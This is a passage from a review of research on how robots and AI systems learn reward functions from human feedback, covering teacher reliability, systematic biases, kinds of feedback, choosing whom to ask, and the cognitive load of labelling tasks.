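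Ghosal and colleagues tested whether it helps to estimate β separately for each kind of feedback. Their method starts with a calibration phase, in which the teacher gives feedback according to a known reward function. The software then finds the β that makes those responses most probable. In simulated navigation tasks, 20 calibration responses were enough for the software to learn new rewards about as well as if it had known the true β. With very noisy teachers, the method did much better than assuming β = 1.

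Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. Suppose the worker mistakenly picks the path worth 3 over the path worth 5. Under the true reward function, this mistake has a probability of 45% if β is 0.1, 12% if β is 1, and less than 0.01% if β is 5. When β is 5, a single mistake can therefore make the robot almost rule out the true reward function. If β is too low and the teacher is reliable, each response still moves the robot's estimate in the right direction, but by less. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend a low estimate of β when a designer can't get an accurate one.

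The teacher's reliability also affects which kind of feedback is most informative. Suppose one path to a shelf is worth 5 and 100 others are worth 3. A teacher giving a demonstration chooses among all 101 paths, while a teacher making a comparison chooses between the best path and one of the others.

| β | Demonstrator shows the best path | Teacher picks it in a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 55% |
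| 1 | 7% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

A reliable demonstration is valuable because it singles out one path in 101. With β = 0.1, however, the demonstrator does barely better than chance and usually shows one of the other paths, which gives the robot very little information. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations were likewise more informative than comparisons when teachers were reliable and less informative when they were very noisy, even though β was the same for both types of feedback. This limits the common approach of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons, an order that Jeon and colleagues had found to be best in their own simulations.

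Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study in which seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the software could choose which kind of feedback to use. However, the researchers had deliberately made demonstrating hard by making the controls slippery. The study therefore shows that a difference in reliability between the two kinds of feedback can matter, but not how large that difference is with ordinary controls.

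The calibration phase may be hard to reproduce outside a laboratory. A person can follow a stated rule such as "red squares subtract two points", but it is less clear how to give someone a known set of preferences about polite conversation. People may also be more or less careful when following someone else's preferences than when expressing their own.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Whatever the value of β, the formula assumes that mistakes are random and that serious ones are rare. But a worker who never thinks more than a few seconds ahead will make the same mistake every time, even if it is serious, so more demonstrations won't average it out.

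Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several such biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and tested how well software could infer each person's reward function from their behaviour. When the software had a correct model of the bias, it often learned more than it could from a person who always acted optimally. This happened at some strength of every bias they tried except one modelled on loss aversion.

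Optimal behaviour can look the same under different preferences. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars no matter how much they valued speed, so the software could barely do better than guess which of four reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and merged otherwise. This gave the software about half the information it needed to identify the reward function.

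Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. A teacher makes more of them when two options are close in value, as in the example of the gamble.

These benefits depend on a suitable model of the person. When the software wrongly assumed that the person's errors were random, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. In one simulated task, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. Software that assumes random errors infers that the person values the two rewards about equally. In many cases, though, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to do better than assuming random errors.

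Estimating β partly protects against this problem, since a low value keeps the robot from relying too heavily on biased behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β helped with simulated short-sightedness and with a bias towards the most intense moments of an experience. It didn't help with optimism, for which the best value of β varied more from one reward function to another. Even where it helped, the software often did much worse than software with a correct model of the bias.

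All of these biased teachers were simulations. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can't assign a bias to a real person, who will have a mixture of them, or check an inferred reward function against the person's true one. People also depart from the best path on purpose, for example to make a demonstration easier to understand, which software could mistake for a bias.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

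Most of these experiments used small grids, where software can consider every possible reward function. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback on ten larger tasks: six in which a simulated body learns to move, three in traffic, and one with a robot arm. They trained expert programs on each task's true reward, then took 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps each from programs at different stages of training and generated feedback on them automatically.

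| Kind of feedback | How the software generated it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Divided the range of clip scores into ten equal bands, numbered 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Preferred the clip with the higher score and skipped near-ties |
| Correction | Let the experts restart from the clip's first state, and kept the best result if it beat the original |
| Demonstration | Used the same expert clips, but set them against random behaviour |
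| Description | Grouped similar pairs of state and action, and gave each group its average reward |
| Descriptive preference | Preferred the group with the higher average reward |

The choice formula does not work for ratings. All ten possible ratings refer to the same clip, so they all have the same reward, and the formula would make them equally likely however good the clip was. Metz and colleagues instead trained the reward model to output the rating as a number. They did the same for descriptions and used the logistic formula for the other four kinds of feedback.

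Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best performance, with exceptions such as a swimming task where demonstrations did best. Comparisons, the usual choice for language models, had no general advantage. On some tasks, including swimming, every kind of feedback produced much worse results than training on the true reward.

Descriptions probably did well in large part because the feedback was simulated. Each description gave the learner the average true reward for a small group of similar situations, so the learner didn't have to work out which of 50 steps deserved the credit. A person would have to give a numerical score to a combination of joint positions and motor forces 10,000 times. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect from people. Corrections and demonstrations were at a disadvantage because they came from expert programs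 that may not have been optimal, while the other four kinds of feedback came directly from the true reward.

Descriptions also held up best when the researchers added random errors. To make the comparison fair, they designed the errors to be of comparable size for all six kinds of feedback, so the experiment can't show what happens if people are better at some kinds than at others.

The reward models trained on demonstrations often matched the true reward poorly, yet in a task with a simulated humanoid they led to nearly expert movement. A reward function can evidently be wrong about the value of many situations and still train a learner to behave well, so it is risky to rank kinds of feedback only by how accurately they recover the true reward.

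Metz and colleagues combined all six kinds of feedback by training a separate reward model for each kind and averaging the predictions. One version gave more weight to models whose predictions were more certain. The combination matched the best single kind on a running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse.

Smaller combinations looked more promising in an earlier set of trials on the running task, which used feedback on single steps. Every pair that left out corrections, the weakest kind in those trials, did better than either kind of feedback alone. Adding corrections tended to lower the results. Neither experiment tested the method that Jeon and colleagues propose, which fits one reward function to all the responses and gives each kind its own β. Such a method could give corrections less weight and keep them from lowering the average.

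### What a perfect teacher could convey

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how far different kinds of feedback would narrow down the reward function if the teacher never made a mistake. In that case β is effectively infinite, so each response rules out every reward function that disagrees with it. The paper measures how much of the space of possible reward functions is left.

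With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the least uncertainty about the reward. Suppose three routes to a shelf are worth 5, 3 and 1. A perfect demonstrator always takes the first, which shows that it is the best but not how the other two rank. Comparisons can also show that the second route is better than the third, which matters if a pallet blocks the first. Corrections can rank two poor routes as well, but only if both start in the same place. An emergency stop compares a path only with a shortened version of itself.

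Larian and colleagues proved that this advantage holds whenever at least one of the extra rankings doesn't already follow from the other feedback. The proof is short because a perfect demonstration, correction or stop is equivalent to a set of comparisons. A teacher who can make every possible comparison can therefore convey everything the other kinds of feedback could, and usually more.

With only five responses of each kind, the order changed, and demonstrations left the fewest possible reward functions in the grid tested. One demonstration shows that the chosen action beats every alternative at each step, while one comparison rules out reward functions on a single point. The choice of questions also matters. In a task with lava, randomly chosen emergency stops taught the robot more than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops tended to occur just before the robot entered the lava, whereas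 two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

Even unlimited feedback of every kind can leave gaps if it all comes from one place. Feedback given in a warehouse without ramps can't teach a robot how much a worker dislikes ramps, so the robot may behave badly in a warehouse that has them. Larian and colleagues designed an algorithm that first picks a few layouts that complement each other, then chooses the feedback to give in them. In two simulated domains, robots taught this way made almost no serious errors in new layouts and did better than robots given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback. The algorithm needs a teacher who already knows the exact reward function, so the results show what good teaching could achieve rather than how a person would teach.

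For the same reason, these rankings don't settle which kind of feedback to ask people for. If the software treats every response as certain, one mistake can eliminate the true reward function, and a person giving a demonstration can make a mistake at every step. Comparing every pair among 101 paths would take 5,050 answers. Larian and colleagues also count each response as one unit of the budget, however much time and effort it takes. A designer choosing between five demonstrations and fifty comparisons would need to know how often the actual teachers make mistakes in each, and how long they can keep going before they start making more mistakes.

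## What makes a person a good or poor teacher

A teacher who never makes a mistake can still teach a robot very little. Suppose a warehouse robot has to learn how close to the edge of a shelf it may set down a jar. The true limit is 5 cm, but the robot starts with a range of 0 to 20 cm. One worker correctly labels placements at 1 and 2 cm as too close and placements at 18 and 19 cm as safe. The limit could still be anywhere from 2 to 18 cm, and a hundred more correct labels at these easy distances wouldn't narrow that range.

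Another worker judges placements at 4 and 6 cm, three times each, but is right only 90% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the majority answer for each placement is right 97% of the time. The six labels therefore correctly place the limit between 4 and 6 cm about 94% of the time.

Teaching quality therefore depends on accuracy, consistency, and coverage, which is whether the labels include the cases the learner needs. A worker who always demands 8 cm is consistent but wrong about every placement between 5 and 8 cm. If a worker's demand instead drifts from 4 to 6 cm during a shift, it is right on average, but the labels contradict each other.

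Teaching also has to fit what the learner already knows. At the start, a label for a placement at 10 cm cuts the robot's range of possible limits in half. Once the robot has narrowed the range to between 4 and 6 cm, the same label adds no information.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

The careless worker's mistakes did little harm because they were random. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this for teachers who follow the logistic choice formula. If the software knows each teacher's rationality parameter β, and every β is finite and above zero, its estimate converges on the true reward function as it collects more random comparisons. This happens because, on average, each answer fits the true reward function slightly better than any false one, and the difference accumulates over many answers.

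For example, if 101 workers judge a placement independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 98% of the time. But suppose they all view a high shelf from the floor, which makes jars look further from the edge than they are. Each worker might then have only a 40% chance of being right about a jar 4 cm from the edge. The majority would be right only 2% of the time, and adding more workers would make it even more likely to be wrong. Showing the workers the view from a camera level with the shelf would help more.

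Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic biases of this kind. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal these biases, because people with the same bias tend to agree.

### Accuracy depends on what the interface asks for

The same person can be accurate with one kind of response and inaccurate with another. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of advice from 20 students with no experience of machine learning. The students trained a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight out of a valley, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Ten students gave evaluative advice, approving or disapproving of the car's last action, and the other ten gave informative advice, telling the car to accelerate left or right next. The researchers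 explained the best strategy to everyone beforehand, and each student initially had half a second per step to respond.

Informative advice was almost twice as accurate as evaluative advice, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the students giving evaluative advice can't have been right much more than half the time, which is about what random key presses would achieve. Their judgment was probably better than that. Bignold and colleagues suggest that many responses arrived one step late. A late "left" is usually still good advice because the car should keep accelerating in the same direction for many steps, whereas a late "wrong" applies to the next action, which may have been right.

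The students giving informative advice also responded on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037) and on nearly twice the share of available steps (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count both differences as significant, but the second qualifies only because they set the threshold at 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05. That threshold exactly matches the p-value for another of their results, the students' ratings of how well the car followed advice.

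Informative advice had another advantage in this experiment because the students already knew the solution. A teacher who can recognize a good delivery but can't plan one may have to rely on evaluation.

### Doing a task and showing someone how

Cui and colleagues cite work by Fisac and colleagues (2020) showing that people demonstrate a task differently when they know a learner is trying to learn from them. They also cite Ho and colleagues (2016), who found that teachers may deliberately take worse actions because those actions convey more.

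Suppose the robot doesn't know whether it may drive on a striped patch of floor. The stripes are harmless, but the shortest route to the shelf, four steps long, doesn't cross them. A worker who is just delivering a jar takes that route, while one who wants to teach the robot that the stripes are harmless might take a six-step route across two striped tiles.

A robot that assumes its teacher is being efficient will misread this detour. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, and the robot considers it equally likely that a striped tile subtracts 2 more points, makes no difference or adds 2 points. With β = 1 and only these two routes, the logistic formula gives an 88% probability that striped tiles add points, so the robot will go out of its way to drive on them.

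To interpret the detour correctly, the robot needs a model of how people teach. Suppose the model predicts that a teacher would take this detour 80% of the time if stripes are harmless and never if they carry a penalty. If stripes are valuable, the predicted rate is only 10%, because a teacher would usually cross all of them to make the point. The robot now assigns an 89% probability to the stripes being harmless.

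But the same model leads the robot to the wrong conclusion when the person isn't teaching. If a worker takes the shortest route just to deliver a jar, the robot infers that a teacher would probably have shown it if the stripes were harmless. It therefore puts the probability that the stripes are harmful at 83%, and avoids them from then on. Software that learns from demonstrations needs a record of whether the person was teaching or working, which a designer can make when collecting the demonstrations.

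### What the teacher knows about the learner

To choose a useful example, a teacher needs some idea of what the robot has already learned. Demonstrations reveal little about this, because the robot only watches. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tested a simple remedy in which the robot indicates, during the demonstration, what it predicts the teacher will do next.

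In an online study, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Participants clicked on objects to show the learner where those objects belonged, and the researchers asked them to use as few examples as possible. Everyone taught once without feedback and then once with a learner that moved to the bin where it expected the object to go. Each participant taught one of three kinds of learner.

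| Learner | Effect of feedback on its sorting | Effect on the teacher's estimate of its ability |
|---|---|---|
| Started with no preference between rules | No difference | More accurate for both rules |
| Started out expecting the nearest bin | Better | No significant change |
| Could not take shape into account | Worse | More accurate for the outer ring |

Feedback improved learning only when the learner began with a wrong idea that it could correct. Its teachers could see it heading for the nearest bin each time, and they responded with more examples from the outer ring. Teachers of the learner that ignored shape did the same, but that learner could never learn the rule. They gave more examples than before and it sorted worse, though they understood better what it couldn't do. Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but not why only one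 kind of learner improved.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the task with a real robot and 17 students, using the learner that initially predicted the nearest bin. The robot turned its head towards the bin it predicted, but the researchers didn't tell the students why. Nine students worked out that the gaze showed the robot's prediction. The others thought it was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding. The gaze improved the robot's learning with the nine students who understood it, but not with the rest. Almost nobody noticed that the robot turned its head more slowly when its prediction was less certain. Huang and colleagues treat these results as trends because the group was small.

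A display can also make people work harder without making them better teachers. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) asked volunteers to train TAMER programs to play Tetris over up to seven days. One group used the ordinary interface, another also saw a graph of the lines cleared in each game, and a third saw a graph of the program's uncertainty about each move. The analysis covers 51 people.

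| Interface | People | Feedback compared with ordinary interface | Average lines cleared after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | – | 927 |
| Performance graph | 16 | 2.7 times as much | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty graph | 19 | 4.9 times as much | 645 |

Both graphs led to significantly more feedback. The differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant (p = 0.27 for the performance graph and 0.24 for the uncertainty graph), although the paper's abstract presents the performance graph as having improved play.

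If the uncertainty graph did harm, the way Li and colleagues calculated uncertainty may explain why. They measured how far the current position was from the three most similar positions that had already received feedback. Any key press therefore lowered the uncertainty shown on the graph, even if the judgement was wrong. People in this group spread their feedback over a wider range of positions, including badly stacked ones that Li and colleagues think were of little use for learning. Those who kept their feedback more focused had better programs.

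### When people know they are training an AI

People may also change their choices because they know an AI will learn from them. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero.

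In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers from $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 of them that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the other 103 people did (p = 0.01). The two groups treated fair offers alike.

These participants could have rejected unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues therefore told some people that only others would meet the AI they were training. This group also rejected more unfair offers.

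But rejecting an offer cost participants very little. In the first experiment, they received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. The experiments show that people will pay something to shape an AI, but not how much they would give up in a decision that mattered to them.

Later work suggests that the effect is robust within this game. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to instil routines they wanted the AI to have. According to an announcement from Arts & Sciences at Washington University in St. Louis, the change persisted even after the researchers told participants that their choices no longer trained an AI.

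*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reversed the incentive. Participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make in a later session. Accepting low offers would have earned participants money immediately and could have taught the AI to accept low offers later. They still rejected unfair offers, which suggests that they were following a sense of fairness more than a calculation.

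Whether such labels are worse depends on what the designer wants to use them for. Software trained on them to predict how people ordinarily respond to offers will overestimate how often people reject unfair ones. If the designer instead wants to know how people think an AI should behave, the altered choices may be better data. In the warehouse, a worker who normally takes a shortcut past a safety barrier might take the long way round while the robot is recording. A robot that copies the recording will be slower than the worker but may be behaving as the worker wants it to.

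### Deciding whom to ask

Teachers differ in reliability, yet most systems treat their labels as if they all came from one person. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that three well-known language model projects did this even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. A system could instead estimate each teacher's reliability and choose whom to ask.

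The estimate can come from a comparison that all the teachers answer repeatedly. If a teacher picks the worse option with probability P, and the two options differ in value by Δ, the logistic formula gives:

β = ln((1 − P) / P) / Δ

Suppose one worker picks the worse placement 10% of the time and another 30%. Their log odds of picking the better one are 2.20 and 0.85, so the first worker's β is about 2.6 times the second's, even if nobody knows Δ. Freedman and colleagues estimated β this way for two simulated teachers with values of 0.01 and 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, a typical error of about 0.25. This is accurate enough to tell a reliable teacher from a random one, but perhaps not to rank two similar ones.

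The calculation also requires knowing which option is worse. If the software uses the majority's answer instead, a bias that most teachers share will make the few who avoid it look unreliable.

Barnett and colleagues found that a robot can sometimes learn more by asking a less reliable teacher than the most reliable one, because random mistakes help to show how close two options are in value. Suppose one shelf is better than another by either 1 point or 2. A more reliable teacher, with β = 5, picks the better shelf more than 99% of the time in both cases. A less reliable teacher, with β = 1, picks it 73% of the time if the difference is 1 point and 88% if it is 2, and the robot can tell these two rates apart after enough answers.

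Barnett and colleagues designed software that asks the teacher whose answer should most reduce the expected error in its estimate. In simulations with 21 teachers, it learned restaurant preferences more accurately than software that always asked the most reliable teacher or software that picked teachers at random. It tended to ask reliable teachers first, to learn which features people liked, and then less reliable ones, to learn how much those features mattered.

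Active teacher selection, the method of Freedman and colleagues, also chooses when to request feedback. At each step the software either acts on the information it already has or consults a teacher, which lowers its reward. It plans several steps ahead to judge whether an answer would be worth that loss. In one simulation, it recommended conferences to a student and could consult three professors, of whom one answered at random, one almost at random and one nearly perfectly. It earned more reward than software that gathered feedback for a fixed period and then stopped. When it could choose when to consult a professor but not which one, it usually failed to find the best conference.

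The comparison with a fixed period somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. The competing software consulted only the middle professor, whose β was 0.01. With the relevance scores in the paper's example, that professor would be right at most 52% of the time. Some of the new method's lead must come from access to a much better teacher.

In another simulation, the "teachers" were Covid tests that differed in price and accuracy, and the software had to find the better of two vaccines. A strategy that never ran a test earned slightly more on average because it saved the cost of testing, but it never learned which vaccine worked better. Active teacher selection found the better vaccine with few tests.

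All of these simulated teachers made random mistakes according to the logistic formula, and each had the same β for every question, though a real worker may judge fragile jars very well and heavy crates poorly. Freedman and colleagues also kept the set of possible reward functions small enough for the software to track the probability of each one, which is impossible with the neural networks that score a language model's answers.

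Both methods also assume that all teachers want the same thing. If most workers want jar handles to point right and a few left-handed workers want them to point left, the software will treat the left-handed workers' answers as mistakes and may stop asking them. Freedman and colleagues warn that reliability estimates could exclude people by education, seniority or cultural background in this way. They suggest auditing the estimates for bias and adding fairness constraints to how the software distributes its questions.

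## Cognitive load and its effect on feedback

A teacher's reliability can change during a shift. A worker who judges jars well in a quiet aisle may make more mistakes while also watching for forklifts. The worker knows as much as before but has less attention for the jars.

Cognitive load is the share of a person's working memory that a task occupies. Working memory holds the information a person is using. For example, if a robot plays two clips one after the other, a worker has to remember the first while watching the second.

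Fatigue differs from cognitive load because it builds up over time, even in easy work. Pressing thumbs-up for the thousandth time takes little working memory, but the worker may no longer be looking at what they are rating. Frustration is an emotion, which a worker can feel just from watching a robot fail to follow an instruction. Usability is how easily people can operate an interface, and even one with only two buttons can require a hard judgement. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Longo (2018) that found workload and usability to be separate measures, so combining them may predict performance better than using either alone.

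### Measuring load

Researchers can estimate cognitive load by adding a second task. In a study by Koppol and colleagues, participants answered questions while watching a circle that changed colour, and pressed a key whenever it turned pink. The more working memory a question uses, the slower participants should be to press the key.

A second task can measure cognitive load only if it is hard enough to compete with the first without overwhelming people. *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023) reports a crowdsourced experiment in which people solved probability problems while remembering a pattern of dots. Performance on the dot task showed no differences in load between the formats used to present the problems. The formats may have been equally demanding, or the measure may have been too insensitive. The paper suggests adjusting the second task to each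 person's ability.

Asking people directly is simpler. The Paas scale is a single question about how much mental effort a task took, answered on a nine-point scale. One rating covers the whole task, so it can't show which moment was hard. People use the scale differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 7. Comparing several ratings from the same person reduces this problem.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) has separate ratings for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Averaging the six ratings can hide what made the work hard. A worker who pushes a heavy robot arm all day might get the same average as one who compares long documents. On the System Usability Scale, people rate how much they agree with statements about a system, such as that it was easy to use. A good score doesn't mean that the judgements they made while using the system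 were easy.

The time a task takes isn't a reliable substitute for any of these. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), people reported significantly lower load when they labelled conversations with the paper's tool than with spreadsheets, but the tool had no noticeable effect on how long they took.

### Four kinds of interaction compared

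Koppol and colleagues used most of these measures to compare showing, categorizing, sorting and evaluating. They recruited 150 online workers and analysed data from 144, with 72 on each of two tasks. Everyone answered five questions for each of the four kinds of interaction. The researchers varied the order to balance out the effects of practice.

One task involved landing a simulated lunar lander upright between two flags. Participants flew it with four keys (showing), rated a video of a landing thumbs-up or thumbs-down (categorizing), chose the better of two videos (sorting), or used a slider to select the best part of a video (evaluating). In the other task, participants typed a one-word caption for an image, rated an existing caption thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two captions, or marked the parts of the image that best justified a caption.

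| Measure | Lunar lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Reported mental effort | Highest for selecting the best part; higher for comparing than for thumbs | Highest for marking the image |
| Time per question | Longest for selecting; longer for comparing than for flying or thumbs | Longest for marking |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for flying and thumbs than for comparing or selecting | Highest for typing a caption, then thumbs |
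| Reaction time to the circle | Slower when flying than when giving thumbs | Fastest when marking |
| Preferred order | Flying, comparing, thumbs, selecting | Thumbs, comparing, typing, selecting |

Participants in both tasks also found evaluating the most frustrating and the hardest to use. In the lander task, they preferred comparing two videos to giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even though comparing took more effort and time.

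People found flying easier than selecting part of a flight, although flying offers far more possible responses. In a flight of 100 steps, a participant could select any of 5,050 continuous stretches but could fly about 10⁶⁰ different sequences. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people take mental shortcuts and don't consider every possible flight before pressing a key, or every word they know before typing a caption.

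In the captioning task, reaction times contradicted the ratings. People responded to the pink circle fastest while marking parts of the image, the interaction they had rated as hardest. Koppol and colleagues point out that participants spent longer on these questions and so had more chances to respond to the circle, which may have affected their reaction times. They add that unknown factors may influence how much effort people think they are making. The first explanation fits the lander task less well, since selecting also took the longest there but reactions weren't significantly faster.

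People reacted more slowly while flying the lander than while giving thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, although they didn't rate flying as significantly more effort. Some of the delay may have come from using the keyboard, since their hands were already busy with the controls.

The researchers chose simple versions of each interaction. Flying with four keys is much easier than guiding a robot arm with many joints, and selecting the best part of a clip is only one form of evaluation. They did not test corrections. They also used time and confidence to gauge performance, although a person can be confident in a wrong answer.

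### Demonstrating or correcting

*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) found that corrections were easier for participants to give than demonstrations. Participants defended a simulated airport by using five drones to intercept an enemy drone. In the first round, they controlled all five by setting points on a map for the drones to fly to. In the second, a trained program flew the drones and participants stepped in when they thought it necessary. Each round took 30 to 40 minutes and ended with the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

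The eleven people who completed both rounds and the questionnaires reported lower mental demand (p = 0.0006), effort (p = 0.003) and frustration (p = 0.001) when correcting. They also reported less time pressure and better performance, while physical demand did not differ significantly.

This is consistent with the finding that evaluating is harder than demonstrating. A lunar lander is one vehicle with four controls, whereas these demonstrators had to coordinate five drones. People making corrections also left most of the flying to a program that already won about 85% of its games. In a warehouse, guiding a robot arm through one short movement might be easier than finding the mistake in a recording of it, but running five robots at once would probably be harder than occasionally correcting one.

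The size of the difference is uncertain, however. Everyone demonstrated first, so practice may have made the second round easier. Another 19 people agreed to take part but did not finish the study, and they may have found it harder to cope than those who did.

### How the learner's behaviour affects the teacher

Teachers' experience also depends on what the software does with their input. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) introduces a learner for people who give spoken directions. If the teacher says "right", the learner moves right for a set number of steps and then returns to choosing its own actions. It also stores the advice for each place it passes and follows it again on later visits. New advice for the same place replaces the old, so the teacher can correct a mistake.

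In a simulated rescue, a learner that followed each instruction for five steps needed only two instructions, "down" and "right", to complete the task in ten steps. A simulated teacher that gave advice at random moments got worse results with this five-step setting, because the learner sometimes kept walking into a wall until the next advice arrived. A person would see the problem and give a new direction. Krening and Feigh also point out that a simulated teacher never gets frustrated, so they tested the method with people.

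Twenty-four people each trained this advice-following learner and another that used policy shaping, which treats praise and criticism as evidence about the right action. Each learner had to find an injured person and reach an exit while avoiding radiation. People found the advice-following learner less frustrating (p = 0.0046) and better understood how it used their input. It also earned more reward after less training time.

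Krening and Feigh conclude that both learners took equal effort because the number of instructions did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.26). But counting instructions doesn't measure mental effort. Judging a move that has just happened may take more or less thought than saying "left".

Participants said they were frustrated by feeling powerless, not understanding the learner's choices, being unable to give more complex instructions, and waiting for the learner to respond. *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) quotes one participant who wanted to stop the learner from jumping into a radioactive pit but could only criticize it afterwards.

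This comparison changed both the kind of feedback and the way the software used it. A second study kept the feedback the same and varied only the software. In it, 24 people gave the same four spoken directions to four versions of one learner. One version followed each direction for a single step. The other three could follow it for five steps, but one responded immediately, one responded only some of the time, and one waited two seconds before starting. People found the immediate five-step version the least frustrating and the delayed version the most frustrating. The teacher's frustration therefore depends on the learning software as well as on the buttons or words the teacher uses.

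Feigh and Krening also report that people got worse results from the version they liked least. Frustration may have made them teach badly, but the delay could have caused both the frustration and the worse results. If a warehouse robot travels at one metre per second and a worker says "left" at a junction, a two-second delay makes it turn two metres too late, even if the worker is calm.

In both studies, teachers could see the whole map. Real teachers often know less about the environment, and *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* aimed to reproduce that situation.

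### From load to a worse learner

Designers worry about cognitive load because a demanding question may lead people to give worse responses, which become worse labels and produce a worse learner. The experiments by Koppol and Islam show that the kind of interaction affects how much load people report, but separate evidence is needed to show that load worsens the responses, the labels and the learner.

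Cognitive load could make responses worse. A worker comparing two clips who can't remember the first may guess or always pick the second. Psychological research on load gives good reason to expect such effects, but evidence from long labelling projects is harder to interpret because researchers rarely measure load.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The students' agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, this means two students chose the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% of the time in the seventh.

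The students may have been getting tired. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were labeling without much thought. But their average run grew only slightly, from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. Given the dataset's overall mix of labels, even careful annotators would average runs of about 1.6 labels on tweets in random order.

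Rushing doesn't explain the drop in agreement well. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds, but the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply three batches later, after their speed had levelled off. The students also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed on as on the others.

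Timing predicted agreement better. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, but 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. Later batches overlapped with tests and deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. The delay may have caused disagreement, perhaps because students drew the line between negative and neutral differently on different days. But the tests and deadlines could have caused both the delays and less careful work. The study didn't measure load, so it can't separate these explanations.

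People don't always get worse at teaching over a long project. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024) compared people's success at teaching robots in the first and second halves of an experiment. With the same base model, the average change was only −0.6%. Their ratings of mental demand, effort, performance and frustration did not differ significantly between their first and last days. Comparing separate days could miss tiredness that builds up within a session and disappears overnight. The study of the conversation-labelling tool found signs of fatigue after about an hour.

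Taking the majority answer from several workers can keep some wrong answers from becoming labels. If heavy load reduces the accuracy of three workers from 90% to 80% and their mistakes are independent, the majority's accuracy falls from about 97% to about 90%, which roughly matches one worker without the extra load. This protection disappears if load makes all three use the same shortcut, such as approving any jar that is standing upright.

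Filtering can also remove poor responses. Islam and colleagues trained their learners only on games that the drones had won. This would have excluded some badly planned demonstrations, although the teachers had still put time and effort into them.

Islam and colleagues measured both workload and learning two years after Cui and colleagues pointed out the lack of direct studies. A learner given 500 corrected games won more than 80% of its games within 1,000 training episodes, while one without demonstrations needed at least 3,500 episodes to reach that level. The corrected games also led to significantly better learning than 500 full human demonstrations.

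The lower workload may have helped, but the corrected games also contained better training data. They combined a trained program's flying with human corrections and covered 2,761 more distinct positions than the full demonstrations. The learner could have benefited from this variety even if making the corrections had been exhausting.

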